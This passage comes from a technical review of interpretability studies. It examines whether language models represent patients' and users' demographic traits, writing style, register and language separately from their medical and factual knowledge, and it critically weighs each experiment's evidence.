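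The map is weak evidence that these things are separate. For every method except clustering, the researchers kept the layers with scores in the top quarter, so they would have found a location even for knowledge spread almost evenly through the network. Some of the age prompts have little to do with patients. The prompt in the deletion test was about how long people live around the world, and the one in the sensitivity test was about the age at which someone is legally an adult. Age was also readable far beyond layer 5. In a two-dimensional projection of Llama's activations, a straight-line fit explained 98% of the variation in age on average across all layers. In GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, most of the analyses pointed to the second half of the network, so the models don't share the same order.

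The patching prompts come closest to showing the model using a picture of the patient. They describe a 75-year-old with memory problems, whose expected diagnosis is dementia, and a 5-year-old with the same problems, for whom it is epilepsy. The model has to combine the stated age with medical knowledge, so a layer that restores "dementia" when copied from one run to the other could carry the age, the diagnosis or both.

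Marinescu and colleagues also found a gap in Llama's representation of age between 17 and 18, which they attribute to a learned boundary between teenagers and adults. Their projection method can exaggerate gaps, but if this one is real, Llama doesn't represent age along a single straight direction, and erasing one direction would leave some age information behind.

### Changing the gender of an invented patient

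In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to write vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients with a given disease, without specifying the patients' sex. The model made 94% of patients with multiple sclerosis female, and 98% of those with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. In the United States, about 76% of patients with multiple sclerosis and 64% of those with sarcoidosis are female.

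To find where the model holds the patient's gender, the researchers used activation patching:

1. They ran the model on "The patient is Male" and saved the feed-forward block's activation at the word "Male" in one layer.
2. They ran the model on the vignette prompt and put the saved activation in place of the one at a chosen token in the same layer.
3. They measured how much more likely the model became to give the patient's gender as "Male".
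4. They repeated this for other layers and tokens.

Their measure was the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of "Male" before the change and p* is the probability after it. If the probability rises from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.47/0.94, or 0.5, so the change produced half of the largest possible increase.

The score, averaged over six diseases that the model associates with women, was highest at the last piece of the disease's name in layer 18, in the middle of the network. The model therefore holds information about the patient's gender at the word "sclerosis" before it has written anything about her. For sarcoidosis and rheumatoid arthritis, an earlier piece of the name gave a higher score, perhaps because "rheumatoid" is enough to identify the disease.

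Copying the activation at its original size did not flip the gender. When the researchers multiplied it by two or more, all 1,000 vignettes for each disease described a man. Such a large activation might disrupt the model, so they used a second language model to measure the text's perplexity, which hardly changed. In the opposite experiment, an activation from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96% without scaling, and to 100% when doubled.

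This is strong evidence that the model uses the information, but weaker evidence that gender can be separated from medical knowledge. In one printed example, Ms. Sarah Johnson, aged 42, becomes Mr. John Smith, aged 45, and both have multiple sclerosis, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. Perplexity shows only that the new text is fluent, which it would still have been if the illnesses had shifted towards those more common in men. The researchers did not count how often symptoms or past illnesses changed along with the gender.

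### From prostate cancer to nurses and teachers

In the most revealing experiment, Ahsan and colleagues ran the model on the vignette prompt for prostate cancer, which never mentions gender, and saved the activation at "prostate". When they copied this activation into the prompts for other diseases and scaled it up, it also made every patient male.

They then tried the same activation outside medicine, on unfinished sentences such as "The nurse was fired because". From 17 sentence templates and 28 professions stereotyped as female, they kept the 46 sentences that the model continued with a female pronoun. They used 20 of these to choose a scaling factor of 5 and tested it on the other 26. The pronoun changed in 25 of them, and in the last one when they raised the factor to 7. In the nurse sentence, for example, the model originally wrote that "she repeatedly failed to follow" something, and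 the activation changed "she" to "he".

The printed continuations stay on the subject of nurses, secretaries and teachers, with no sign of cancer or hospitals. An activation taken from a medical word therefore changed the person without obviously adding medical content. The simplest explanation is that the model has a general representation of gender that it uses for patients and everyone else. If so, a developer could remove much of the model's medical knowledge without changing this part of the patient model. Erasing gender to make medical answers fairer would also affect stories, job references and other texts about people.

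The activation may instead just favour words such as "he", "his" and "male". The word "prostate" must often appear near such words in the training text, and a factor of 5 is a strong intervention. Pronouns alone can't show whether the model represents the patient as male or is just more likely to produce male words. A better test would use facts that depend on sex but need no gendered word, such as whether the model still suggests pregnancy as a possible cause when a patient of unstated sex reports nausea.

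### Race is harder to move

The model made 69% of its sarcoidosis patients Black and 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with about 38% and 21% of adults with these diseases in the United States. Ahsan and colleagues tried to change the patients in each group to three other groups. Changing activations in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20 had an effect, but changing a single layer worked less well than it had for gender, even with scaling. Changing up to 11 neighbouring layers at once worked better, so they concluded that information about race is more dispersed than information about gender.

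The comparison isn't quite even because the researchers treated gender as having two values, so a push away from "female" nearly always ends at "male". A push away from "Asian" can end at any of several groups, only one of which counts as a success. This difference could explain some of the apparent dispersal.

### Effects on predicted depression

Changing the model's picture of a patient's gender matters more if it alters a medical judgement. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, leaving out any that mentioned depression or conditions specific to one sex. They replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient" and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. This time they copied activations from the residual stream rather than the feed-forward block and inserted them at the last token of the prompt. They doubled the activations and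 used layer 18 for gender and layer 20 for race.

For each summary, they subtracted the prediction for the male version from the prediction for the female version, counting "at risk" as 1 and "not at risk" as 0. They did the same for Black and white versions. The table gives the average differences in percentage points. For comparison, the last column shows the results when the prompt stated the trait in words.

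| Comparison | Trait inserted into activations | Trait stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 3.50 ± 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Black minus white patients | 8.25 ± 5.8 | 4.3 |

Given the same clinical details, the model predicted depression more often for women and for Black patients. The figures for inserted gender and race are averages over four wordings of the question, and the uncertainty is large compared with the differences, so the larger figure for race is not good evidence that race matters more than gender. When the prompt also asked for the patient's gender or race, the model named the inserted gender about 95% of the time and the inserted race about 78% of the time.

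Inserting the trait at the last token cannot change how the model processed the summary, because the summary comes before that token. The experiment shows that a trait can affect the model's judgement when it answers, but did not test whether the model also processes the notes differently when they identify the patient as a woman from the start. In a separate test on one patient with a worsening cough, the average position of the correct diagnosis in the model's list differed by 0.24 places between the male and female versions. A similar effect could occur in treatment advice.

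### A feature that mixes race and circumstance

In a follow-up study, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for race among sparse autoencoder features in the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe to tell Black from white patients using hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which state the patient's race. The most predictive feature scored 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, where 0.5 is chance. It responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

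Increasing this feature raised the share of patients whom the models judged likely to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason. Ahsan and Wallace read this as an effect of race, but the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and altercations with the police, so increasing it might suggest violence directly, whatever race the model assigns. Researchers can't separate these explanations using the activations because they have no clean way to change only race there.

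Switching the feature off worked well for invented patients. The table gives the percentage of vignettes with a Black patient. The instruction in the third column was to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

| Condition | Unchanged model | With instruction | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88 | 64 | 46 |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B) | 85 | 71 | 52 |
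| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99 | 84 | 73 |

Switching off race-related features worked much less well on realistic tasks, such as judging from a hospital note whether a patient was at risk of a disease. The researchers wrote each patient's race into the note and compared how strongly the model preferred "Yes" over "No" when the patient was Black and when the patient was white. Switching off seven features in the smaller model and nine in the larger left the gap unchanged in three of five tests. In the other two, it fell from 0.51 to 0.46 and from 0.18 to 0.15. Switching off features in five layers at once worked no better.

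Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be localised in simple tasks but entangled with clinical concepts in realistic ones. The features may also miss some of what the model represents. Jiang similarly found that erasing one direction can leave a second copy intact. Under either explanation, success on invented patients doesn't show that a developer could remove race from how a model processes real notes.

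### Traits a user reveals indirectly

When a doctor replies to a patient on a forum, the patient is also the reader, so a language model's picture of the patient is also its picture of the user. Chen and colleagues' probes for user traits did barely better than a word count, so evidence that this picture causally affects the model's replies is more valuable here than showing that a probe can read another trait.

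Arora and colleagues traced the neuron circuits behind Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's guesses about a user's gender. In their prompts, a user mentioned a habit, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asked for an imaginary Wikipedia summary box about themselves. The researchers filled in the answer up to the gender field, so the model had to guess what came next. They checked how well each neuron's contribution to the guess distinguished one gender from the others. One neuron in layer 24 perfectly separated "male" answers from the rest, supplying 5.2% of the output score for "male" answers and 1.0% for the others. The best neuron for "female" was less selective, at 5.0% against 2.3%.

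These neurons may be involved in producing a gender word, the last step, rather than in inferring gender from weightlifting. An automatic description of the layer 24 neuron mentions "specific gender markers". Of the 16 neurons listed for non-binary users, seven are also on the researchers' list of neurons that are active on every task. A neuron's contribution can evidently vary with the user's gender even if the neuron has no special connection with gender. Arora and colleagues call the dataset relatively contrived and note that the model's inferences don't occur at a fixed token, which makes them hard to find in ordinary conversation.

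In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used longer conversations and asked whether traits can be separated from each other. They wrote matched conversations with and without hints of race, gender or age, such as a holiday or a slang phrase, then asked five models to recommend films. For each pair, they measured how far the hints moved the activations at the end of the final question. Hints that a user was Black, or was a child, changed all five models' recommendations. In those two conditions, larger shifts in activations were associated with larger changes in the recommended films (correlations of 0.39 to 0.85). Hints that a user was white did not change any model's recommendations, and the correlations were weak.

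Two traits can combine simply inside the model and still interact in its answers. When a conversation hinted at two traits, the change in activations was close to a combination of the two separate changes, which is roughly what a factored representation predicts. But the recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate effects. For example, if one hint moved the list by 0.20 and another by 0.10, both together would move it by about 0.19 to 0.22 instead of 0.30.

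The researchers also removed the direction for one trait while the model wrote its answer. This often suppressed that trait's influence more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics, and it left performance on general tests largely intact. But whether the other trait kept its influence depended heavily on the model and the trait. General ability therefore seems easier to protect from such an edit than the rest of the user model.

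### Reading and rewriting beliefs about a user

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang et al., 2026) comes closest to testing what a model infers about a person's aims and state of mind. Five of its 13 user attributes are social traits, such as income and education. The other eight include emotional state, intent, trust in AI, and whether the user wants the truth or only confirmation. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on about 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts.

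Their method has four steps:

1. After a conversation, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user. They vary the wording and the order of the options and average the answers. The result is what the model believes, whether or not it is true.
2. They take the 4,096 activations at the last token of the conversation, in one layer, and compress them into 128 numbers.
3. They give a second copy of the model the same question without the conversation, and add the 128 numbers to its residual stream.
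4. They train the compression and the insertion until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. The model's own weights never change.

In symbols, with h for the activations after the conversation and s for those of the second copy,

v = Ah and s′ = s + Bv

The matrix A computes the 128 numbers v from the conversation, and B writes them into the second copy. That copy is not given the conversation, so anything it gets right about this particular user has to come through v.

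The researchers tested reading by training probes to recover the model's beliefs. The table gives the probes' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and here weight rare answers as heavily as common ones. Random vectors score 0.32. The researchers tested writing by pushing the model from one belief to another, such as from "male" to "female", and counting how often its answers changed.

| Model | Reading: 128 numbers | Reading: all activations | Writing: 128 numbers | Writing: all activations | Writing: random direction |
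|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

A probe can read almost as much from the compressed activations as from the full ones, and the beliefs are much easier to change in compressed form. Part of this advantage comes from training, because the researchers trained B to change answers to these same questions, while steering with the full activations had no such training. B may therefore have learned an effective way to influence the model that the model doesn't use on its own. In some of the researchers' examples, though, changing a belief also affected output outside the quiz, including a story's main character and a film recommendation.

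The beliefs are only partly separable. When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama, 37% of the answers about the other twelve changed. Some spillover is reasonable because some attributes, such as income and education, are related in real life. But the directions for intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and interaction style were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. More than half of the training texts were adversarial prompts, which probably differ from ordinary chats in all four respects at once, so the similarity may be an example of the problem Joshi and colleagues warn about.

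Llama also refused the same harmful requests less often when the researchers made its picture of the user's intent more benign, though it still refused most of them. Changing the user's inferred gender had no more effect than a random change. The model's picture of the user can therefore influence a decision that seems to depend only on the request.

Stated and inferred traits may have different representations. Probes trained on sentences such as "I don't have much money" scored 0.99 on similar sentences in Llama but only 0.43 on beliefs inferred from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. A probe for stated facts may therefore not capture the whole patient model. However, Holmov and colleagues used four fixed phrasings for each trait and split the data by the task that followed, so the same phrasings appeared in training and testing. The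 probe could have scored 0.99 by recognising those phrasings.

Of the study's six emotional states, "stressed" is the closest fit for the woman with the cough. None of the 13 attributes covers what a user believes about the subject of the conversation, so the study can't show whether a model represents her suspicion of cancer separately from its own conclusion that lisinopril is causing the cough. A model needs both to write a reassuring reply, which has to address her fear without treating it as correct.

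### Steady knowledge and changing answers

If a language model's picture of the patient is separate from its medical knowledge, telling it who is asking should leave that knowledge intact. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026), using general questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. They told Llama 3.3 70B that the user had one of 18 identities, such as teenager, Hindu or unemployed person, so the model did not have to infer the identity.

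Probes on the model's attention heads distinguished true from false answers with 86% to 87% accuracy for every identity. The accuracy of the model's own answers differed by up to 3.8% between identities. Relative to the average, answer accuracy varied more than three times as much as probe accuracy (1.12% against 0.33%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that identity affects decoding, the process that turns the model's internal state into an answer, rather than the model's knowledge.

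This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The probe score is an average over the ten best heads, so a loss in one head could cancel a gain in another. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean equal knowledge, because a probe could be right on 86 of 100 questions for a teenager and on a different set of 86 for a pensioner. And when the model answers, it may not rely on the facts that the probes found.

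The experiment also didn't look for a representation of the user. The results would be the same whether the model has a separate picture of the person that it uses to choose an answer, or has no such picture and the word "teenager" makes some answers slightly more likely. The steady probe results suggest that much of the knowledge survives a change of identity, but they can't distinguish a separate user model from a late influence on the output.

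The two possibilities are compatible, since a trait can have its own representation and still act late. In OLMo, the patient's gender is represented in the middle layers at the name of the disease, before the model writes anything, but inserting a gender at the last token still changes the predicted risk of depression. None of these studies has tested for a double dissociation between a patient's traits and the medical facts.

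Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by removing an identity from the question when it is irrelevant to the answer. Their system can then adapt the tone to the user afterwards. Across four tests, this cut the variation between identities by an average of 77%. It would work equally well whether identity distorts the model's knowledge or only its answers, because the model generates the content of the answer without the identity in its input.

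## Writing style and register

Zhang and colleagues' system adapts the tone of an answer after its content is settled. This works only if tone can change without changing the content, at least in the written text. In the forum example, a model should be able to swap "query" for "question", or write in the style of a hospital letter, and still attribute the cough to lisinopril.

### Language, dialect, register and style

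A dialect is the variety of a language spoken by a group, usually from one region or social class, and people mostly keep it across situations. Register changes with the situation, so the same doctor writes differently to a hospital colleague than on a forum. Style is a looser term for the habits that distinguish one writer or text from another, such as short sentences or frequent commas, and many researchers use it to cover register too.

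Linguists measure register by counting grammatical and lexical features. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, counted 67 such features in conversations, research papers, how-to articles, stories and news reports, then asked seven open models to write texts for the same situations. In all five registers, the models' texts differed from human texts more than samples of human text usually differ from each other. Larger models were not consistently closer to human texts. Nieth and colleagues point out that a text can have the right content and still be in the wrong register, though they did not score content.

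### Three hard cases

"Myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" name the same event, so a doctor can usually swap them without changing the diagnosis. Few pairs of medical terms come closer to differing only in register, but the technical term still tends to appear with blood test results and drug doses, and "heart attack" with accounts of how it felt. A direction that distinguishes the two terms could therefore also carry information about how much clinical detail a text contains.

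Hedging is harder to classify because it can change both the tone and the claim. "The lisinopril is probably causing your cough" may be more polite than "The lisinopril is causing your cough", but it is also a weaker claim. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) summarises the linguistic view that hedges let speakers adjust their commitment to a statement, and reports that language models' hedges do not reliably track how certain the models are. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) treats the uncertainty a model expresses as a separate direction from uncertainty about the meaning of the answer. A model may therefore write "probably" mostly out of habit, but a patient will read it as information about her cough, so removing it as a style edit would change what the reply tells her.

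A discharge summary mixes register and content even more, because the format calls for a diagnosis, a list of medicines with doses, and a follow-up plan. To rewrite the forum reply as a discharge summary, the doctor would have to add facts and drop the reassurance. This complicates ablation experiments. If researchers switched off whatever makes a model write discharge summaries, the model might stop listing doses and seem to have lost medical knowledge. To find out whether it had, they would need to ask it for the doses directly.

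Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, define content for each application as whatever must stay fixed, and style as whatever a writer may change. They need this flexibility for attributes like sentiment. Turning a favourable restaurant review into a hostile one changes what it says about the food, though much of the literature counts sentiment as style.

### Splitting headlines into content and style

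Wibisono and Wang tested two existing models that turn a text into a list of numbers meant to capture its style. They used reviews of food and drink, such as "This pumpkin is fabulous and glorious", with praise and criticism equally common for both. Using these numbers, a probe could tell food from drink with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.96 for the two models. Guessing would give 0.5, so the numbers also capture a great deal of content.

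They then tried to learn the split between content and style from 20,000 news headlines. For each headline, a language model wrote a paraphrase with the same content and a headline about university life in the same style. The researchers trained one network to give each headline and its paraphrase similar content vectors, another to give each headline and its style match similar style vectors, and a third to rebuild the original headline from both vectors.

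The rebuilding worked well, but the style vector mostly captured the pattern of word types in a sentence. Combining a headline about a court ruling on New York's electoral districts with the style of one about the Dutch prime minister produced "'Nodes' NYC courting's become last of state district judges". The instructions for writing the style-matched headlines had required exactly the same pattern of word types, so the network learned to treat that pattern as style. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether style can be separated in principle.

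Wibisono and Wang had more success with restaurant reviews, where they treated sentiment as content. They rewrote each of ten reviews in 100 other styles. Favourable reviews stayed favourable on average, and nearly all the hostile ones stayed hostile. But the sentiment became weaker, and a complaint about disgusting soup became almost neutral.

Formality was easier to isolate. In a simulation where formality alone determined the outcome, a method that searched sentence embeddings scored 1.4 out of 2.0, while the best grouping of the same comments by topic scored 0.24. All the comments were about family and relationships, so the result shows only that formality is distinct from topic within that field. That fits what Wettig and colleagues found for web pages in general.

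"Style" also covers many features. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, compiled 1,010 of them in 26 categories, including all capitals, antithesis and euphemism for delicate subjects. They trained a decoder to turn a text's style vector back into written instructions, and it recovered the original instructions better than a language model that read the text directly. The vectors came from a model retrained to give texts by the same author similar vectors, so they don't show how an ordinary language model stores style. But with so many features, it is unlikely that one direction or one set of neurons could hold them all.

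### Telling authors apart with half the words missing

Another way to separate style from content is to remove words from the text. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. They trained each model on 643,041 tokens by its author and held back one book for testing. They repeated this ten times with different samples. Every time, the model trained on a held-back book's author predicted that book better than the other seven models.

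They then repeated the experiment on altered texts. In one version, they replaced every function word, such as "the" or "because", with a placeholder, and in another they did the same to every content word. In a third, they replaced each word with its part of speech.

| What remained of the text | Authors the models could reliably distinguish |
|---|---|
| All words | 8 of 8 |
| Content words | 6 of 8 |
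| Function words | 5 of 8 |
| Parts of speech | 3 of 8 |

Function words are cleaner evidence of style than content words because they carry little information about the plot. Content words reflect subject matter as well as vocabulary. Two of the authors, L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, wrote books about Oz, which a model could recognise partly by their characters' names. But subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on each author's Oz books also favoured the right author for a book set elsewhere. The difference between content words and function words was not statistically significant.

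An author's style therefore leaves traces in both kinds of word, and a model can learn from either. But Stropkay and colleagues used a separate model for each author, and they removed words from the text rather than parts from a network. Their experiment therefore can't show how a single network would store eight styles, or whether it would store them separately from the plots.

### Neurons that respond to Melville

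*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared neuron activations in GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model, as it processed Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and an imitation of equal length by GPT-4. Of the 32,768 feed-forward neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 (83%) had significantly different average activations for the two texts.

This suggests that literary style is highly distributed, with most neurons responding to it at least a little, though the count may be too high. Testing 32,768 neurons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 1,640 false positives even if none of them responded to style. Enkhbayar's methods section describes a much stricter threshold, about one in a hundred million, to correct for this, but he reports the 27,122 at the 5% threshold.

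With the 156 and 153 chunks of text he used, a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations passes the 5% threshold, while the strict one requires about 0.67. One of his tables gives an average difference of 0.45, so many of the neurons would probably fail the strict one. The text and the tables also give different values for the largest difference, 1.4 in one and 3.12 in the other.

At the stated overlap, 14,000 words would fill only about 50 chunks. The real chunks probably overlapped much more. If so, they contained largely the same sentences, which made the differences look more certain than they were.

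Even a reliable count of neurons would not isolate style, because the two texts differ in author, century and plot. GPT-2 also seems to have been trained on *Bartleby*. When Enkhbayar gave the unaltered model the story's opening, it continued with much of Melville's own wording, so some of the neurons may respond to familiar text. Comparing two stories by Melville would show how many neurons differ when the author stays the same.

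Switching off the strongest neurons did not remove the style. Setting 50 neurons in one layer to zero raised the style score from 0.793 to 0.997. But switching off one neuron or five lowered the score, as did switching off neurons in four layers at once. The score combines short words, sentence length and commas, so a rambling sentence full of commas could score very well. Enkhbayar reports no comparison with random neurons and no check on whether the text still made sense. The experiment supports his main conclusion that a neuron can respond to a style without producing it, but it can't show whether style is separable from anything else.

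### A shared direction for slang

Directions have given clearer results than single neurons. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, studied informal language in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model. To stop slang vocabulary from giving the answer away, they chose words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "sick" in "I think I better go home before I'm sick" and in "they look sick!" They collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian, and scored each of 131,072 sparse autoencoder features by

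score = share of slang uses on which the feature is active − share of literal uses on which it is active

A feature active on 40% of slang uses and 10% of literal ones would score 0.30. The researchers took the top 100 features for each language, and in one layer, ten features appeared in all three lists. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, an average of 0.74 features appeared in all three lists, and the most in any one shuffle was seven. Most of the features (210) appeared in only one list, so the model represents slang mainly in ways specific to each language, with a small set of shared features.

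Adding the average direction of the ten shared features to the residual stream made the model's writing less formal in all three languages. It also worked in six languages not used to find the features, including Japanese and Amharic. On a scale from 0 to 1, average formality in those six fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. Another language model assigned these scores, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.62).

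This is good evidence that the model uses a shared representation of informality. That representation probably captures more than register, because "sick" as praise differs from "sick" as illness in meaning and mood as well as formality. Kialy and colleagues accept this and argue that strictly separating register from meaning makes little sense, since speakers express register partly through what they choose to say. Their main experiments measured formality, fluency and whether the output stayed in the right language, but not whether a less formal answer kept the same facts.

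### Simpler words, same facts?

A model writing for patients needs to simplify its answers without distorting them, and prompting alone is an unreliable way to do this. According to *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), models asked for a particular reading level often miss it and often change the meaning.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models as the models summarised conversations, news and scientific papers. They did this by adding a direction for simple language, positive sentiment, toxicity or a chosen topic to the models' activations. Each direction was the difference in activations between two contrasting texts, averaged over 100 such pairs and multiplied by a steering strength.

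Moderate steering towards simple language worked about as well as asking for it. On a difficulty score, the news summaries of the smallest Llama model averaged 6.0 with a neutral prompt, 5.0 with a request for simple language and 4.9 with steering at strength 1. At strength 2 the score rose to 5.4. At higher strengths, steering generally led the models to invent facts and then to repeat themselves. Steering sentiment led them to invent more than steering readability did, which suggests that reading level is easier than sentiment to change without altering the content.

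The evidence on facts is thin, however. Braun and colleagues noticed the inventions by reading examples, and their automatic measures compared each summary with a reference summary. Some of those measures count shared words, so an accurate summary in simpler words could score badly. Small errors can also go unnoticed. In one neutral summary, the World Bank's president warns that the United States is five days from causing an economic disaster unless it raises its debt limit. With moderate steering and a prompt for complex language, the warning becomes a factual claim that the country "is precipitating a global economic calamity".

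Reading level is also hard to measure. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) found that readability scores depend on a text's topic as well as on how it is written. A reply that left out "angiotensin receptor blocker" would probably score as easier to read, even though it no longer named the treatment.

Some registers may also be hard to produce by steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering worked for broad dispositions such as personality, but did badly at imitating public figures and at precise formatting. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. A direction might make the doctor's reply more casual but fail to turn it into a discharge summary, which needs the right sections in the right order.

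A better experiment would list the facts in a medical answer, steer the reading level, and check separately whether each fact is preserved. For example, it would check that "Your own doctor can switch you to a different medicine" has not become "stop taking your medicine".

### Neurons for whole languages

Languages should be the easiest varieties to separate, because they differ in nearly every word. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced a widely used way of finding neurons for them, called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. It works in three steps:

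1. For each neuron, measure the share of tokens in each language on which its activation is above zero.
2. Divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the entropy, which is low when one language dominates.

LAPE = −Σ p′ log p′, summed over the languages

Here p′ is a language's rescaled share. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Chinese tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of Vietnamese tokens. The rescaled shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.64. A neuron equally active on all three would have the maximum entropy, 1.10.

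Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a neuron serves only one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) explains that the method keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, including some that several languages share. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that models encode the writing system more than the structure of the language, so a "Chinese" neuron might respond to Chinese characters rather than to the language itself.

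The larger problem is that LAPE measures how often a neuron is active, not whether it affects the answer. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) therefore traced each answer of LLaMA2-7B back through the network to estimate how much every neuron contributed. For each language, they selected neurons whose contributions were concentrated in a few strong cases. They compared the effect of switching these off with that of switching off equal numbers of LAPE neurons or random neurons. The table gives percentage accuracy on a multiple-choice test in each language, where guessing would score 25%.

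| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Random | 42.5 to 44.9 | 31.7 to 32.7 | 36.0 to 36.8 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |

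Switching off the LAPE neurons changed no score on these tests by more than 1.2 points, and switching off random neurons usually did more harm. A multiple-choice answer is only a letter, so neurons that help to write Vietnamese might not matter here. But in the chat version of the model, switching off the LAPE neurons also changed no score for written answers by more than about 0.3 on a ten-point scale.

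CRANE found neurons that affect a model's performance, but their effects were not limited to one language. Switching off the English neurons lowered performance by 11.0 points in English and 9.1 in Vietnamese. Vietnamese started with a smaller margin above guessing, so it lost a larger share of that margin, 75% compared with 53% for English. Switching off the Chinese neurons harmed English and Vietnamese more than Chinese. Only the Vietnamese neurons clearly affected their own language most, and switching them off also lowered English by 10.6 points. Le and Li call this specialisation selective but "non-exclusive", though "selective" doesn't fit the Chinese neurons well.

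The model may rely on English as a hub for other languages. That would explain why losing English neurons is so damaging across languages. It also fits Kialy and colleagues' experiment, where the model mostly switched to English when steering made it change language.

Armstrong and colleagues also chose neurons by activation but found much cleaner separation between languages. They used the activation's size instead of its frequency, studied newer models, and measured the loss on running text. A neuron that supplies Chinese characters would matter greatly for predicting Chinese prose but very little for choosing between answers A and B. Running both tests on one model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

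### Does fine-tuning change only the style?

If style and knowledge were separate, developers could change one without changing the other. An influential claim is that fine-tuning does roughly this. *LIMA* (2023) named it the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. *LIMA* tested this by fine-tuning a pretrained model on only 1,000 examples, whose questions varied but whose answers shared one style. The resulting model followed instructions well.

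Later work supports part of the claim. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens, and that it adjusts how confidently a model answers without changing where it stores facts. Teaching a model new facts during fine-tuning tends to make it hallucinate more.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) changed only a model's last step, which turns the residual stream into token probabilities. This was enough to reproduce the safety and politeness of a fully tuned model, but a gap remained on mathematics and on questions that tempt people into misconceptions. The researchers concluded that tuning involves more than style.

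Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that this test defines "superficial" too narrowly. They propose measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model:

C(task at a given score | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches the score using the model

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can calculate the shortest length exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked. On arithmetic word problems, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. None of the three pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6% unaided. The best result they could get from an untrained 7-billion-parameter network was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. Nearly all of the information the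 task needs must therefore come from pretraining.

Later training still had a large effect. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model needed about five million bits to reach its best arithmetic score, while the fully tuned version gained little from more than 10,000 bits. In a smaller model, SmolLM3, tuning also raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. The tuning data included training examples for this test, which could explain some of both effects.

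A short program does not necessarily change style. "Always name the wrong drug" takes only a few bytes, but it would change the content of every medical answer without changing the register. A 545-byte program that more than doubles an arithmetic score is hardly a change of style either. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that pretraining supplies most of the information, but they do not measure whether the rest concerns style.

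### From outputs to parts

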